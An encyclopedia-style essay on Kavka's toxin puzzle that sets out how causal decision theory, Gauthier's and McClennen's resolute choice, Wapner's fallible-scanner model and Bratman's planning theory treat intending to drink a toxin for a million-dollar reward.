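# Causal decision theory on Kavka's toxin puzzle

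## Kavka's offer and what causal decision theory says about it

The toxin puzzle is a thought experiment about intention and rational choice that the philosopher Gregory Kavka published in 1983. It belongs both to decision theory, which studies what it is rational to choose given one's beliefs and aims, and to the philosophy of action, which asks, among other things, what an intention is. An intention is roughly a state of being settled on a future act, and it normally leads to the act unless one revises it. In the puzzle, a person can earn a million dollars by intending to drink something that will make her ill for a day. She does not have to drink it. A clear-headed person seems unable to collect the money, even though the offer looks easy to meet.

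The problem is clearest for a follower of causal decision theory (CDT), the view that one should choose the act whose causal effects have the highest expected value, holding fixed what the act cannot influence. When the time comes to drink, nothing she does can affect the money, so she will see no reason to drink. She can work this out in advance, and if she knows she will not drink, it is hard to see how she could intend to.

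### The offer

In *The Toxin Puzzle*, Kavka (1983) imagines an eccentric billionaire who places a vial of toxin in front of an agent. Drinking it would make her painfully ill for a day, but would not threaten her life or have lasting effects. The billionaire will pay her a million dollars tomorrow morning if, at midnight tonight, she intends to drink the toxin tomorrow afternoon. A brain scanner will detect at midnight whether she has that intention, and she has no doubt that it works. If she does, the money will be in her account by 10 a.m., hours before she is due to drink the toxin, and she is free to change her mind once she has the money.

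Her first idea is to intend tonight and change her mind in the morning. But a person who at midnight plans not to drink does not intend to drink; at most, as Kavka puts it, she intends to intend. Her son, a Pentagon strategist, then proposes that she bind herself. She could promise someone who would never release her, or arrange that, if she fails to drink, all her assets go to her least favourite political party or a hitman kills her. Any of these would work, because each would give her a strong new reason to drink, and people have no difficulty intending what they have strong reason to do. The contract forbids them all, along with hiring a hypnotist to implant the intention and arranging to forget the relevant facts. She may make a promise to herself, but that would help only if she were one of the rare people who take pride in never releasing themselves from such promises.

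The banned side bets would change what drinking is worth in the afternoon, while the banned hypnosis and forgetting would change the agent's mind by bypassing her reasons. Without them, she faces the offer with her ordinary ability to reason, full information and no incentive to drink beyond whatever the offer itself supplies. Late in the evening she looks for evidence that drinking and winning are at least correlated. She learns that nobody has received the offer before (or, in a variant, that past winners drank less often than past losers). As midnight approaches, she grits her teeth and mutters that she will drink.

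Kavka draws two conclusions. One is that intentions are dispositions to act that are based on reasons for acting, meaning features of the act or its consequences that the agent values. If intentions were inner commands, the agent could watch the clock and issue one at midnight. On his account she cannot form the intention, because she would get the million for intending to drink, not for drinking, so it gives her no reason to drink, and the day of sickness gives her a reason not to. He compares intention to belief. Evidence limits what a person can believe, even when a different belief would benefit her, and reasons for action limit what she can intend in much the same way.

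Kavka also concludes that reasons to intend can diverge from reasons to act. People ordinarily judge an intention both by its effects and by whether the intended act makes sense, and the two standards seldom disagree. When they do, as in this case, he thinks the agent must give up rational action, rational intention, or some other part of her rationality, such as her correct belief that she can win without drinking. It is not quite clear how strong a claim he means to make, because at one point he makes the weaker claim that the agent cannot form the intention "or [has] extreme difficulty doing so".

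### The forerunner in nuclear deterrence

The case grew out of a conversation with the philosopher Tyler Burge about Kavka's earlier paper "Some Paradoxes of Deterrence" (1978), which became the first chapter of his *Moral Paradoxes of Nuclear Deterrence*. The paper describes a nation that can prevent a nuclear attack only by threatening to retaliate. The nation probably could not keep a bluff secret, so the threat works only if it really intends to retaliate. But retaliation would kill millions of innocent people, and the nation recognises that if it were attacked anyway, it would have conclusive moral reasons not to retaliate.

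The intention in this example is beneficial because of what Kavka calls autonomous effects, which are effects of having an intention that do not depend on anyone carrying it out. The philosopher Michael Bratman calls the good ones autonomous benefits, and his term has become common in discussions of the toxin case. The million dollars in that case is a pure example of an autonomous benefit.

Kavka had already made most of the later argument in 1978. He observed that a deliberately formed intention both completes the act of forming it and begins the act intended. One can therefore call it rational because forming it is beneficial, or irrational because the act it begins is a bad one. He also allowed that some exceptional people could perhaps produce a disposition to retaliate just by pledging to. But he argued that this would not count as rationally intending to retaliate, because a rational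 intention has to come from the agent's view of the reasons for the act, and this disposition does not.

The toxin puzzle differs from deterrence cases mainly in that the intention is unconditional. A deterrent intention, if it succeeds, prevents the occasion for acting on it, so a defender of deterrence can hope that the agent never has to decide whether to carry it out. In the toxin case, the agent always faces that decision the next afternoon. The stakes are also private and small, which removes the moral questions and leaves only the question about rationality.

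### Causal decision theory, dominance and sophisticated choice

Kavka does not state his argument in terms of CDT, but the afternoon reasoning is CDT's own. The theory starts from a list of acts and a list of states, the ways the world might be that bear on the outcome. In a version that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* credits to the philosopher David Lewis, the expected utility of an act A is

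EU(A) = Σ P(K) × U(A and K)

where each K is a complete hypothesis about which of the things that matter to the agent her present act would influence, and in what way. The weights P(K) are the same for every act. That is what "holding fixed" comes to: an act gets no credit for being a sign of a good state that it does nothing to bring about.

One act *dominates* another if it has a better outcome in every state. CDT always prefers a dominant act, provided that the states do not causally depend on the choice. The textbook chapter *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* gives the example of a student who reasons that she will either pass or fail, that not studying is more fun in either case, and that she should therefore not study. Whether she passes causally depends on whether she studies, so she cannot use dominance to decide.

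The usual test of causal decision theory (CDT) is Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick introduced to philosophy in 1969. An agent may take either a closed box alone or both the closed box and a clear box holding $1,000. A reliable predictor has already put $1 million in the closed box if it predicted that she would take only that box, and has left it empty otherwise. Under CDT, she should take both, because her choice can't change the contents and, whatever they are, taking both gets her $1,000 more than taking the closed box alone.

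The other close relative comes from Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*. A driver stranded in the desert promises a stranger a large reward, payable at home, for a lift. The driver cannot lie convincingly and never does what he believes will be worse for him. Paying once he is home would be worse for him, so he knows he would not pay. The stranger can tell, and the driver remains stranded. *Parfit's Hitchhiker*, an article on LessWrong, a web forum about rationality and AI, says that the CDT agent "dies in the desert."

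Parfit's driver loses his lift because he foresees that he won't pay for it later. Decision theorists call his way of planning *sophisticated choice*, which means predicting what one will choose later and adopting only plans that one expects to carry out. A myopic planner considers only present preferences and would plan to pay. Levy (2009), in *On the Rationalist Solution to Gregory Kavka's Toxin Puzzle*, borrows this contrast from Edward McClennen to restate Kavka's point. The agent might do well to stay myopic until midnight, attending only to her present wish for the money, but she cannot help considering what she will prefer tomorrow.

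### The numbers in the afternoon and at midnight

Suppose that the agent would pay $50,000 to avoid the day of illness, and that utility goes by money. There are four ways for things to turn out:

| | Drinks | Does not drink |
|---|---|---|
| Intended at midnight | $950,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Did not intend at midnight | −$50,000 | $0 |

Take the afternoon first. Let p be her credence, or degree of belief, that the money reached her account. Drinking cannot change whether it did, so p is the same for both acts:

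- EU(drink) = 950,000p − 50,000(1 − p) = 1,000,000p − 50,000
- EU(not drink) = 1,000,000p + 0(1 − p) = 1,000,000p

Not drinking is better by $50,000 whatever p is. This is dominance, and the proviso holds, because the transaction ended in the morning.

She does not need to estimate p, because she can check her balance. This makes the afternoon verdict harder to avoid than the one in Newcomb's problem. Evidential decision theory, CDT's main rival, weighs outcomes by their probability given the act, so in Newcomb's problem it favours taking only the closed box, because doing so is evidence that the box contains a million. But once an agent has seen her balance, drinking gives her no further evidence about the money, so evidential decision theory also puts not drinking $50,000 ahead.

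The calculation is different at midnight, because the payment is still undecided and the intention would cause it, through the scanner. Let q be the chance that she drinks if she forms the intention. Forming it is then worth $1,000,000 − $50,000q, which is at least $950,000, while not forming it is worth nothing. If forming the intention were an option, like pressing a button, CDT would recommend it, even if she were then certain to drink.

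So according to CDT, intending to drink the toxin is rational but drinking it is irrational. These verdicts are consistent because the intention and the act have different effects. Defenders of CDT accept a similar split in Newcomb's problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that CDT can approve of cultivating a disposition to take one box before the predictor makes a prediction, while still holding that taking one box is irrational. Kavka's agent has less opportunity to prepare in this way, because there is only one evening to do it and the contract bans the obvious methods.

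*Intentions and instability* (Bales 2018) defends the view that the options decision theory evaluates are formations of intentions, which would allow CDT to rank intending to drink the toxin. Bales does not discuss the toxin, but one of his points applies to it. He holds that an agent who expects to revise an intention should value it by the outcome she will end up with. In his example, a button may kill the person who presses it. Intending to press it is pointless because the agent would drop the intention and would have wasted a little effort. In the toxin puzzle, however, an intention to drink that she later dropped would still be worth the whole million, less the effort. CDT's valuation therefore does not stop her from intending to drink, and if anything does, it is that the intention is not available to her.

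### The argument in three premises

The case for saying that it is unavailable runs as follows, from the agent's side, on the evening of the offer:

1. Tomorrow afternoon I shall follow CDT and not drink.
2. I know this tonight.
3. I cannot intend to do what I know I shall not do.

It follows that she cannot intend tonight to drink, and given a scanner that makes no mistakes, that she cannot win.

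The calculation above supports premise 1 if we also assume that she will still accept CDT tomorrow and act on it. Premise 2 requires only that she can do the same arithmetic tonight and knows what kind of agent she is. The ban on forgetting prevents her from getting rid of this knowledge.

Premise 3 has the least to do with decision theory and is the most open to dispute. Parfit relies on it in his example of the driver. If someone suggests that the driver could get home just by deciding to keep the promise, Parfit replies, "I cannot decide to do what I know that I shall not do." Kavka's version is slightly different. In Levy's reconstruction, the key step is that I cannot intend what I believe to be fundamentally irrational, meaning something I have no good reason to do and a substantial reason not to do. Levy mentions the version about knowledge in a note, as a possibly acceptable alternative.

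The two versions differ in the case of a smoker who sees no good reason to smoke tomorrow, and good reason not to, but knows from experience that she will. Kavka's version implies that she cannot intend to smoke, while the version about knowledge leaves open whether she can. For a reliable follower of CDT, the two versions rule out the same intentions, because she knows she will not do something exactly when she has conclusive reason not to do it.

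Levy agrees that the intention is the rational one to have, but points out that it does not follow that a rational agent must be able to have it. That inference assumes that a rational agent can always form a rational intention, which is the question at issue in the puzzle.

Most of the well-known answers deny premise 1. David Gauthier and McClennen defend *resolute choice*, on which a rational agent adopts the best plan and then follows it because she adopted it. On their view, she would therefore drink, and CDT is wrong about what she should do in the afternoon. Wolfgang Spohn keeps CDT but revises the causal model it is applied to, so that following CDT no longer means leaving the toxin alone. Timeless and updateless decision theory, which people on LessWrong have developed and discussed, are alternatives to CDT on which the agent drinks. Bratman denies none of the premises. He defends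 a principle close to premise 3 and accepts that a rational agent will go without the money. Anyone who thinks the agent can take the million and then leave the toxin by clear thinking has to reject premise 3, since premise 2 is hard to deny for an agent who knows herself this well.

### A scanner that makes mistakes

The last step of the argument, from having no intention to having no money, depends on the scanner. Wapner (2024), in *Mathematizing the Toxin Puzzle*, asks what happens when it can err. His model also adds something that Kavka's story lacks: the agent makes a statement about her intention, and a lie detector judges whether the statement is true. Write M for the prize and T for the cost of the illness. Let Psen be the probability that the detector catches a lie, and Pspec the probability that it accepts a true statement. With M at $1,000,000, T at $100,000 (twice the price used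 above), Psen at 0.8 and Pspec at 0.9, the four options come out like this:

| | States her intention truthfully | Lies about it |
|---|---|---|
| Intends to drink | Pspec × M − T = $800,000 | Psen × M − T = $700,000 |
| Does not intend to drink | M(1 − Pspec) = $100,000 | M(1 − Psen) = $200,000 |

The odd-looking $100,000 is the figure for an agent who honestly says she will not drink, but whom the machine wrongly classifies as lying one time in ten.

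This does change the puzzle. With a perfect machine, an agent who cannot intend to drink gets nothing whatever she does. Because this machine misses one lie in five, she can falsely claim the intention and expect M(1 − Psen), which here is $200,000. The three premises do not rule this out, because she can lie about an intention without having it. CDT therefore recommends that she bluff.

However, intending to drink and saying so, in the top row, is still the best option in the table. It is worth $600,000 more than the bluff, but Wapner concedes that a rational agent cannot take it, because she knows that she will have no reason to drink when the day comes. His figures understate her loss, because they subtract T from the payoff of everyone who intends to drink, as if intending guaranteed drinking. An agent who could form the intention and then not drink the toxin would expect $900,000.

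The problem remains even if the machine is not especially accurate. Honest intending is worth more than bluffing whenever Psen + Pspec − 1 is greater than T/M. With the illness back at $50,000, the two accuracies need only add up to more than 1.05, and a coin toss would give 1. Wapner cites estimates of between 0.70 and 0.80 on both measures for present-day lie detection. At 0.75 each, honest intending is worth $700,000 and bluffing $250,000. He therefore suggests that someone could run the puzzle as a real experiment, to see whether people believe they must drink to make their stated intention genuine. He knows of no study that has done so.

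Bluffing earns money only when the detector makes a mistake. If the detector catches 99 lies in 100, a bluff is worth $10,000 on average. With the scanner Kavka describes, a bluff is worth nothing.

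## Gauthier and McClennen on why drinking can be rational

Gauthier and McClennen reject premise 1, that the agent will follow CDT in the afternoon and not drink the toxin. If a rational agent would drink, and can know this the night before, nothing stops her from intending to drink and collecting the money. Levy calls this the Rationalist Solution and considers it arguably the most popular answer among philosophers. However, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) notes that those who find it absurd to drink the toxin count it against a theory if the theory implies that drinking is rational.

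### McClennen's resolute chooser

McClennen (1990) discusses the toxin puzzle only as a side topic, in the chapter "Connections" of *Rationality and Dynamic Choice*. The rest of the book is mostly about people who do not evaluate risks as expected utility theory requires, for instance because they are more risk-averse than it allows. Such people may make a plan and then, halfway through, prefer to abandon it. A myopic chooser adopts such a plan and then abandons it, while a sophisticated chooser rejects any plan she expects to abandon. A resolute chooser adopts the best plan and follows it because she adopted it, even when she would choose differently if she were deciding afresh.

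In the toxin case, the sophisticated chooser ends with $0. Kavka's contract forbids her from arranging a penalty severe enough to make her drink. If it didn't, she could pay a lawyer $10,000 to draw one up and clear $940,000. The resolute chooser intends to drink, is paid, and drinks without needing a penalty, so she ends with $950,000 after the cost of the illness.

The two choosers disagree about *separability*, the principle that what is rational at a later point depends only on what still lies ahead. McClennen states it as a condition on decision trees, diagrams that show which choices an agent may face and in what order. Deleting everything before a given point in a tree leaves a smaller tree with the same options and outcomes from that point on. Separability requires an agent who reaches that point through the larger tree to choose exactly as she would if she had started there.

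If a woman inherited a million dollars in the morning and found a vial of the same toxin in the afternoon, she could drink it and have the equivalent of $950,000, or leave it and have $1,000,000. Nobody thinks she should drink it. Kavka's agent has the same two options once the money is in her account, so by separability she should not drink it either.

McClennen can accept CDT's afternoon calculation, which puts not drinking $50,000 ahead. But to conclude that the agent ought not to drink, we also need this principle, that only the consequences from that point on matter. CDT has the principle built in, because it ranks acts by their effects, and nothing she does in the afternoon affects the plan she made at midnight.

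McClennen drops separability because agents who obey it do worse by their own standards. Levy reports that McClennen describes the case as a coordination problem within one person. At midnight the agent prefers $950,000 to nothing, and she still will in the afternoon. She gets the money if she can count on her later self to cooperate. McClennen (1993), in *Rationality, Constitutions, and the Ethics of Rules*, argues similarly about social rules. He says that on the standard theory of rational choice, people can treat a rule only as a "maxim", not as a real constraint, so they have to settle for a second-best outcome.

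McClennen's resolute agent drinks even though she gains nothing further by drinking, not even the pleasure of keeping to her plan. If she took enough pleasure in following through to outweigh a day of illness, drinking would be rational under CDT. It would also be consistent with separability, because the pleasure would still lie ahead of her.

### Gauthier's test

In *Assure and Threaten*, Gauthier (1994) reaches the same verdict by asking what makes a way of deliberating rational. He starts with a story adapted from Hume. Two farmers have crops that ripen a week apart, and each would do better if they harvested together. The farmer whose crop ripens first is about to sell his farm and retire to Florida, so he will gain nothing by returning his neighbour's help. The neighbour will help only if the first farmer sincerely assures him that he will return it. If rational people always do what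 will be best for them from that moment on, the first farmer cannot give this assurance, and both harvest alone.

Gauthier rejects the reply that the farmer has still done as well as a rational person can. He argues that being rational does not limit what a person can do in the way that a lack of strength or skill does. The farmer could return the help if he had sufficient reason to. If he aims for his life to go as well as possible, and acting on what he takes to be his reasons predictably makes it go worse, Gauthier thinks he is mistaken about what his reasons are.

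An objector then suggests that the farmer make himself irrational by convincing himself that he will have sufficient reason to help when he will not. But if deliberating this way makes his life go best, Gauthier sees no reason to call it irrational. He proposes that a way of deliberating is rational if using it makes one's life go as well as possible, counting both the acts it selects and the acts it makes possible, such as giving a sincere assurance. An act is rational if a rational way of deliberating would select it.

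Someone who deliberates in this way would not honour every commitment. If he promises to meet a friend tomorrow, forgetting that he needs the time to prepare for an important interview, then, morality aside, he should break the promise. But he should honour some commitments even though he could have made better ones. If he offers $100 for something the owner would have sold for $50, and feels free to back out once he realises this, nobody who knows him will sell him anything. He should pay the $100 because he is still better off than if he had made no offer, whereas keeping the appointment would leave him worse off than if he had made no promise.

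Gauthier turns this into a test that compares two expectations:

- E₁ is how well the agent's life will go if she takes the best act that is compatible with her earlier commitment.
- E₂ is how well it would have gone if she had made no such commitment.

An act is compatible with a commitment if she could have made the commitment while consciously intending to do that act. If E₁ is at least as great as E₂, she should do what she committed to. If E₁ is smaller, the commitment has proved foolish, and she should do whatever is best from then on.

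For the toxin, E₁ is $950,000 and E₂ is $0, because only drinking is compatible with having sincerely intended to drink. She should therefore drink. Neither expectation includes the $1,000,000 outcome, in which she intends to drink and then does not. Gauthier accepts that this can happen but, like Kavka, denies that anyone can plan it.

On this view, unlike on CDT, whether she should drink depends on whether she received the money. If the scanner had failed and the money had never come, E₁ would be −$50,000 and she should not drink the toxin. She also should not drink it if it turned out to do more than a million dollars' worth of harm.

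Gauthier also tries to make the verdict seem less strange. Suppose the agent could convince the donor only by spending the night tied to a couch, with a tube in her mouth and a timer set to release the toxin at eight in the morning. Most people would put up with this for a million dollars. Gauthier argues that it would surely be better to decide to drink and avoid the night on the couch. He thinks it "mad not to be the sort of person who would drink the toxin". The example shows that the intention is worth having, which CDT also accepts. It gives weaker support to the claim that drinking is rational, because the person on the couch has no choice to make in the morning.

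Gauthier returned to the case in "Rethinking the Toxin Puzzle" (1998). He keeps the verdict and still compares intending and drinking with not intending at all, but he distinguishes intention from belief more sharply. In a passage that Levy quotes, he argues that an agent cannot come to believe she has a reason to drink just because the belief would be profitable, since the profit has no bearing on whether the belief is true. The benefit of an intention can give her reason to form it and carry it out, but the benefit of a belief gives her no comparable reason to hold it. She needs an actual reason to drink, and at midnight she must expect that she will still find it sufficient the next day.

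### Threats that have failed

In 1984 Gauthier had defended the simpler view that it is rational to carry out an intention whenever it was rational to form it and things are as one expected. He concluded that a nation could rationally retaliate after its nuclear deterrent had failed, but he withdrew that conclusion in *Assure and Threaten*.

Gauthier's example is again about two farmers, neighbours who maintain a lane together. The first proposes to stop helping because he knows the second needs the lane and will maintain it anyway. The second threatens to let it fall into ruin. Suppose the threat fails. If the second farmer carries it out, he will have no usable lane. If he had never made it, he would be maintaining the lane alone, which he prefers. E₁ is therefore smaller than E₂, and he should not carry out the threat. Since he can foresee this, he cannot sincerely make it either. Retaliation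 after a failed deterrent fails the test for the same reason. Drinking the toxin and retaliating are both irrational according to CDT and both rational according to Gauthier's 1984 theory. According to his 1994 theory, only drinking is rational.

MacIntosh (2013), in *Assuring, Threatening, a Fully Maximizing Theory of Practical Rationality*, points out that after this change, people who want to avoid massive harm can no longer deter it, precisely because they are so averse to it. Some assurances become impossible too. In one of Gauthier's examples, exchanging help with a neighbour has a 0.8 chance of being worth 8 to the agent and a 0.2 chance of being worth 0, while going without help is worth 5. The exchange is worth 6.4 on average. But if the agent is unlucky, honouring the assurance will leave him with 0, when he could have had 5 by never giving it. He can therefore promise only that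 he will help if his luck is good, and that is not enough to persuade the neighbour.

A fallible scanner would create the same difficulty in the toxin case. Suppose it missed a genuine intention one time in ten. Intending to drink, and then drinking whether or not the money came, would still be worth $850,000 on average. But under Gauthier's test, the agent would not have to drink if the money did not come. She could therefore form only a conditional intention, to drink if paid, while the billionaire asks for an unconditional one.

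Gauthier can still justify carrying out some threats by applying the test to policies. Suppose a firm always retaliates when competitors cut their prices. Even if it loses by retaliating in a particular case, it can rationally do so if it is still better off than if it had never had the policy. But no policy can justify carrying out a threat that would ruin the agent, because the ruin would outweigh everything the policy had gained. Gauthier admits that his account therefore does not always let a rational agent adopt the intention with the best prospects.

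### Parfit's threat-ignorer

In *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*, Parfit argues that a disposition can be worth acquiring but irrational to act on. He imagines two people on a desert island who cannot hide their intentions from each other. One has a bomb, always carries out his threats, and tries to use them to enslave the other. The other protects himself by becoming someone who ignores threats. Then, in a momentary lapse, the first man threatens to blow them both up unless he gets a coconut. Gauthier once accepted that the threat-ignorer should refuse and die, because he had good reason to acquire his disposition.

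The 1994 test avoids that result. If dying over a coconut leaves the man worse off than if he had never become a threat-ignorer, he should hand it over. But Parfit adds that the disposition saved the man's life some time ago, and that a rescue party has just landed on the beach, so he will soon be free if he gives up the coconut. If he refuses, he will die, but he will still have lived longer than he would have without the disposition. Parfit is objecting to a version of Gauthier's view about dispositions, but the 1994 test makes the same comparison. If becoming a threat-ignorer counts as adopting a policy, then under that test he should again refuse.

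Gauthier's best reply is that the man may reconsider. *Assure and Threaten* allows a reasonable change of mind when circumstances differ significantly from those the agent anticipated, and the man may not have anticipated a rescue party. The toxin agent cannot appeal to this, because the afternoon turns out exactly as she expected. However, Parfit can stipulate that only a disposition with no exception for disasters would have protected the man equally well. If the man foresaw even this danger when he acquired the disposition, the appeal to changed circumstances fails.

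Gauthier could instead say that it is rational to act on a disposition only while having it still makes one's life go better. That would save the threat-ignorer, but as Parfit notes, it would also permit people to break promises once they had received the benefit. It would also free Kavka's agent from drinking, since by the afternoon her intention has already earned the million. So Gauthier cannot answer the threat-ignorer example this way and still hold that she should drink. A day of illness is much easier to accept than death, but the threat-ignorer example still counts against his principle that an agent should keep to a commitment whenever she is still ahead overall.

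### From a rational intention to a rational act

Levy objects to inferring that each part of a plan is rational because the whole plan is. He agrees that intending to drink and then drinking is better than not intending to drink at all, which Gauthier establishes by comparing the outcomes of the two courses. But Levy argues that we should judge the act of drinking by the same standard, comparing its outcome with that of not drinking, and then drinking is worse by a day of pain. Even if people do better overall by sticking to good plans, this does not make every step in a good plan rational.

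The obvious reply is that Levy's standard reintroduces separability, because it evaluates the afternoon act as though nothing had come before it. Gauthier treats acts differently from beliefs because he thinks a belief is judged by whether it is true, whatever procedure led to it, while no comparable standard exists for a single act. On his view, an act's rationality depends entirely on the deliberation that would select it. Levy can fairly ask for more argument here, since most people begin by assuming that an act can be better or worse in its own right. Levy is less convincing when he says Gauthier accepts that a rational course can include irrational acts. In *Assure and Threaten*, Gauthier concedes only that this position involves no formal contradiction, and then rejects it.

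Parfit makes a related point against Gauthier's claim that anyone who accepts a policy must also accept the acts it requires. He argues that the benefit of a policy may come from the intention alone, in which case the acts are unwelcome side effects. The toxin case fits this description, because the scanner detects the intention and the drinking contributes nothing. Gauthier can answer that the agent cannot have the intention unless she expects drinking to be rational. But that explains why she needs drinking to be rational without showing that it is rational.

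Mele (1996), in *Rational Intentions and the Toxin Puzzle*, criticises both Gauthier and McClennen over this connection between rationally forming an intention and rationally acting on it, and questions the two conclusions that Kavka drew from the case. A later paper, *So why can't you intend to drink the toxin?*, argues that intentions depend on the reasons that actually motivate an agent. On this view, ordinary people cannot form the intention to drink, but an extraordinary agent can, such as Ted, a character in Mele (1992), *Intentions, Reasons, and Beliefs*. If so, Gauthier and McClennen would have to show both that drinking is rational and that this conclusion could move the agent to drink.

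### The money is already in the account

Gauthier's main complaint against CDT is that its followers end up poorer. A causal theorist can accept this and deny that it counts against the theory. Some situations reward irrationality, and Parfit says that a good theory of rationality should admit this. He points out that Gauthier himself imagines a demon who rewards false beliefs about rationality, and that Gauthier agrees the beliefs would still be false. The causal theorist sees the billionaire similarly, as someone who pays for an intention that a person who reasons correctly cannot form.

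MacIntosh raises a further difficulty, which he calls the reversion problem. If it is rational to adopt a disposition because of how others will respond to it, then once they have responded, it seems rational to go back to the old one. Kavka's agent would have good reason to revert at 10 a.m. Gauthier can reply that if she expected to revert, she could not have formed the intention at midnight. MacIntosh prefers to have the agent change her aims first, for instance by coming to care more about keeping promises than about her original goals. If Kavka's agent came to care more about carrying out her intention than about avoiding the illness, drinking would be rational even under CDT. But she would have to make this change before midnight, without hypnosis or any other method the contract bans.

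If her aims stay the same, the causal theorist replies that the money is already in the bank. Gauthier's test compares $950,000 with the $0 she would have had if she had never formed the intention. But by the afternoon she can neither bring about nor avoid the $0 outcome, and Gauthier himself says that the second expectation need not correspond to any choice still open to her. The comparison may explain why she was right to want the intention at midnight, but it is no guide to what she should do now.

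## Bratman on which intentions can be formed and kept

Michael Bratman agrees with the causal theorist that the agent should not drink the toxin once the money is in the bank. But he does not think that a rational person always does what she prefers at the moment of action. People often have good reason to stick with a plan that they would not choose now, and Bratman wants to explain when. His account must explain why a person can rationally refuse a second drink because she planned to, without implying that Kavka's agent should drink the toxin.

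### Why plans resist reconsideration

In *Planning and the Stability of Intention*, Bratman asks why people form intentions about the future instead of deciding everything when the time comes. One reason is that deliberation uses time and attention, which are often scarce at the moment of action. People also need to coordinate with others and with their own later activities. If Bratman intends to fly home to San Francisco on Sunday, he can arrange the rest of his weekend around the flight, and his spouse can plan to meet him.

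The intention to fly also gives him the new problem of how to get to the airport, and his other intentions limit the solutions. He can't take the afternoon limousine because he is meeting a friend then, so he weighs a taxi against the bus. His plans must be consistent with one another and with his beliefs, and he must fill in the means in time to carry them out. Because intentions guide reasoning in these ways, Bratman treats them as distinct states rather than combinations of desire and belief.

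Plans would be of little use if people kept reconsidering them, so an intention normally stays in place unless something relevant changes, and sometimes even when something does. Suppose a man has decided to see a play instead of a piano concert, and finds at the theatre that tickets cost more than he expected. He might switch if he thought it through again, but that would take time and effort and may upset other plans, so it can be reasonable for him just to buy the ticket. People rarely deliberate about whether to reconsider and instead rely on habits. Bratman counts such a habit as reasonable if it does enough, over the long run, to get them what they want.

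McClennen thought that this theory should lead Bratman to accept resolute choice. If long-run benefits, including coordination with one's later self, can justify a habit of sticking to plans, they should also justify a habit of drinking the toxin as planned, which would earn a million dollars. Bratman replies with J. J. C. Smart's objection to rule utilitarianism, which judges rules by their consequences and acts by whether they fit the rules. If someone follows a rule only for its good consequences and sees that breaking it this time would have better ones, Smart calls it "superstitious rule-worship" to follow it anyway. Bratman concludes that a habit of not reconsidering should not bind a person when it is obvious to her that she would do better to change her plan, unless she has reason to distrust her judgment. In the toxin case, it is obvious by the afternoon that she would do better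 not to drink.

Bratman suggests that the restriction may not apply to someone designing an artificial planner. The designer can build in whichever strategy works best overall, which in some situations might be resolute choice. A person who wants reasons for her acts as well as her habits cannot choose a strategy on that basis alone.

### The linking principle and two ways of applying it

This reply creates a difficulty in cases of temptation. Someone at dinner may find it just as obvious that she would now prefer a second drink. In *Toxin, Temptation, and the Stability of Intention*, Bratman (1999) tries to distinguish temptation from the toxin case.

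In Bratman's version of the toxin case, the agent must intend on Monday to drink the toxin on Wednesday, and the money arrives on Tuesday. He compares her with Ann, who enjoys beer at dinner and a good book afterwards, but can't concentrate on the book if she has had more than one beer. Before dinner, she prefers one beer and the book to more beer and no book. Every evening, after the first beer, she prefers a second, and after dinner she prefers the book again. Ann and the toxin agent can each see in advance which plan would be best to settle on, and that they will later prefer to abandon it even though they will have learned nothing new.

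According to Bratman's linking principle, one cannot rationally settle on an intention if one expects that abandoning it will be rational. In the exact wording, which Holton's course handout *Strength of Will* (2009) reproduces, the agent must reach the intention by deliberating and must expect to have rational control over whether she carries it out. The principle therefore does not cover an intention that a hypnotist implants or the night on the couch that Gauthier imagined.

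To apply the linking principle, we need to know what it will be rational to do later. On what Bratman calls the standard view, this depends on how the agent ranks her options at the time of action. Combining the principle with this view gives sophisticated choice, which implies that the toxin agent cannot rationally form the intention to drink. Bratman accepts this. But sophisticated choice also implies that Ann cannot rationally settle on having only one beer, because she knows she will rank the second beer higher when the time comes. Bratman thinks this conclusion about Ann is mistaken, since people can rationally resolve to resist temptations they expect.

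Resolute choice keeps the linking principle but rejects the standard view. On this approach, Ann stops at one beer, as Bratman thinks she should, but the toxin agent drinks the toxin. Bratman objects that this neglects the fact that "as agents we are temporally and causally located" (quoted in Alberts, *Bratman on Intending*). On Wednesday, the agent controls only what happens from Wednesday on.

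### Looking back from the end of the plan

Bratman's alternative is the no-regret condition, which concerns how the agent will later view what she did. It has two parts:

- If she sticks with her plan, she will be glad that she did.
- If she abandons it, she will wish that she had stuck with it.

When both are true, and other things are equal, she should stick with the plan even though she now prefers not to.

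Ann meets the condition because after dinner she will want to be able to read. The toxin agent fails both parts. If she drinks, she will spend a day ill, knowing that she would have had the money anyway. If she doesn't drink, she will be healthy and have the money, with no reason to wish she had drunk. The condition is about whether she will be glad that she followed through on Wednesday, when the money no longer depended on it. A resolute chooser might say that she will be glad to be the kind of person who drinks, since that is how she got rich, but being glad of that doesn't meet the condition.

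She can foresee this on Monday, so she expects that it will be rational to abandon the intention. By the linking principle, she therefore cannot rationally form it. Bratman agrees with CDT about the toxin but not about Ann, because CDT recommends the second beer given her preferences at dinner.

Alberts reads Bratman as saying that the ideal agent forms the intention on Monday, collects the money and then declines to drink. The linking principle excludes that view, so Bratman avoids Alberts's otherwise serious objection that nobody can intend to do what she believes she will not do. Hinchman, in *Narrative and the Stability of Intention*, gives a better reading, on which the agent cannot form the intention because she expects she would reasonably abandon it.

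It is less clear why Ann's later regret should matter at dinner. If regret were only an unpleasant feeling, she could weigh it against the pleasure of the beer, and Bratman would be adding nothing to ordinary forward-looking choice. Bratman says more in *Personal Rules and Rational Willpower* (2005), using the example of someone whose policy is to have one glass of wine at dinner. The policy has a presumption in its favour, but her present preference for a second glass would normally override it. Otherwise she would be guilty of policy worship, much like what Smart called rule-worship. However, a person who makes plans normally identifies with how she will see things later, so knowing that she will regret the second glass can take away her present preference's usual authority.

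He also argues, without relying on regret, that her policy has a better claim to express where she stands than her preference for a second glass tonight, because the policy organises her conduct over many evenings and the preference is only about tonight. Neither argument helps the toxin agent. Her intention concerns a single afternoon, and her wish not to be ill is not a passing temptation, because she has it before, during and after the time for drinking.

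Holton objects to the no-regret condition with the case of Yuri, who has fallen in love with both Tonia and Lara. Whichever woman he is with, he is convinced that she is the one and vows to commit to her, but he keeps ending up back with the other. Nobody trusts him any more, and all three can see that he should choose one woman and stay with her. But if Yuri is contented by nature, he won't regret abandoning his choice, and if he is discontented, he won't be glad that he kept to it. He fails the condition either way, although it would be rational for him to keep to his choice.

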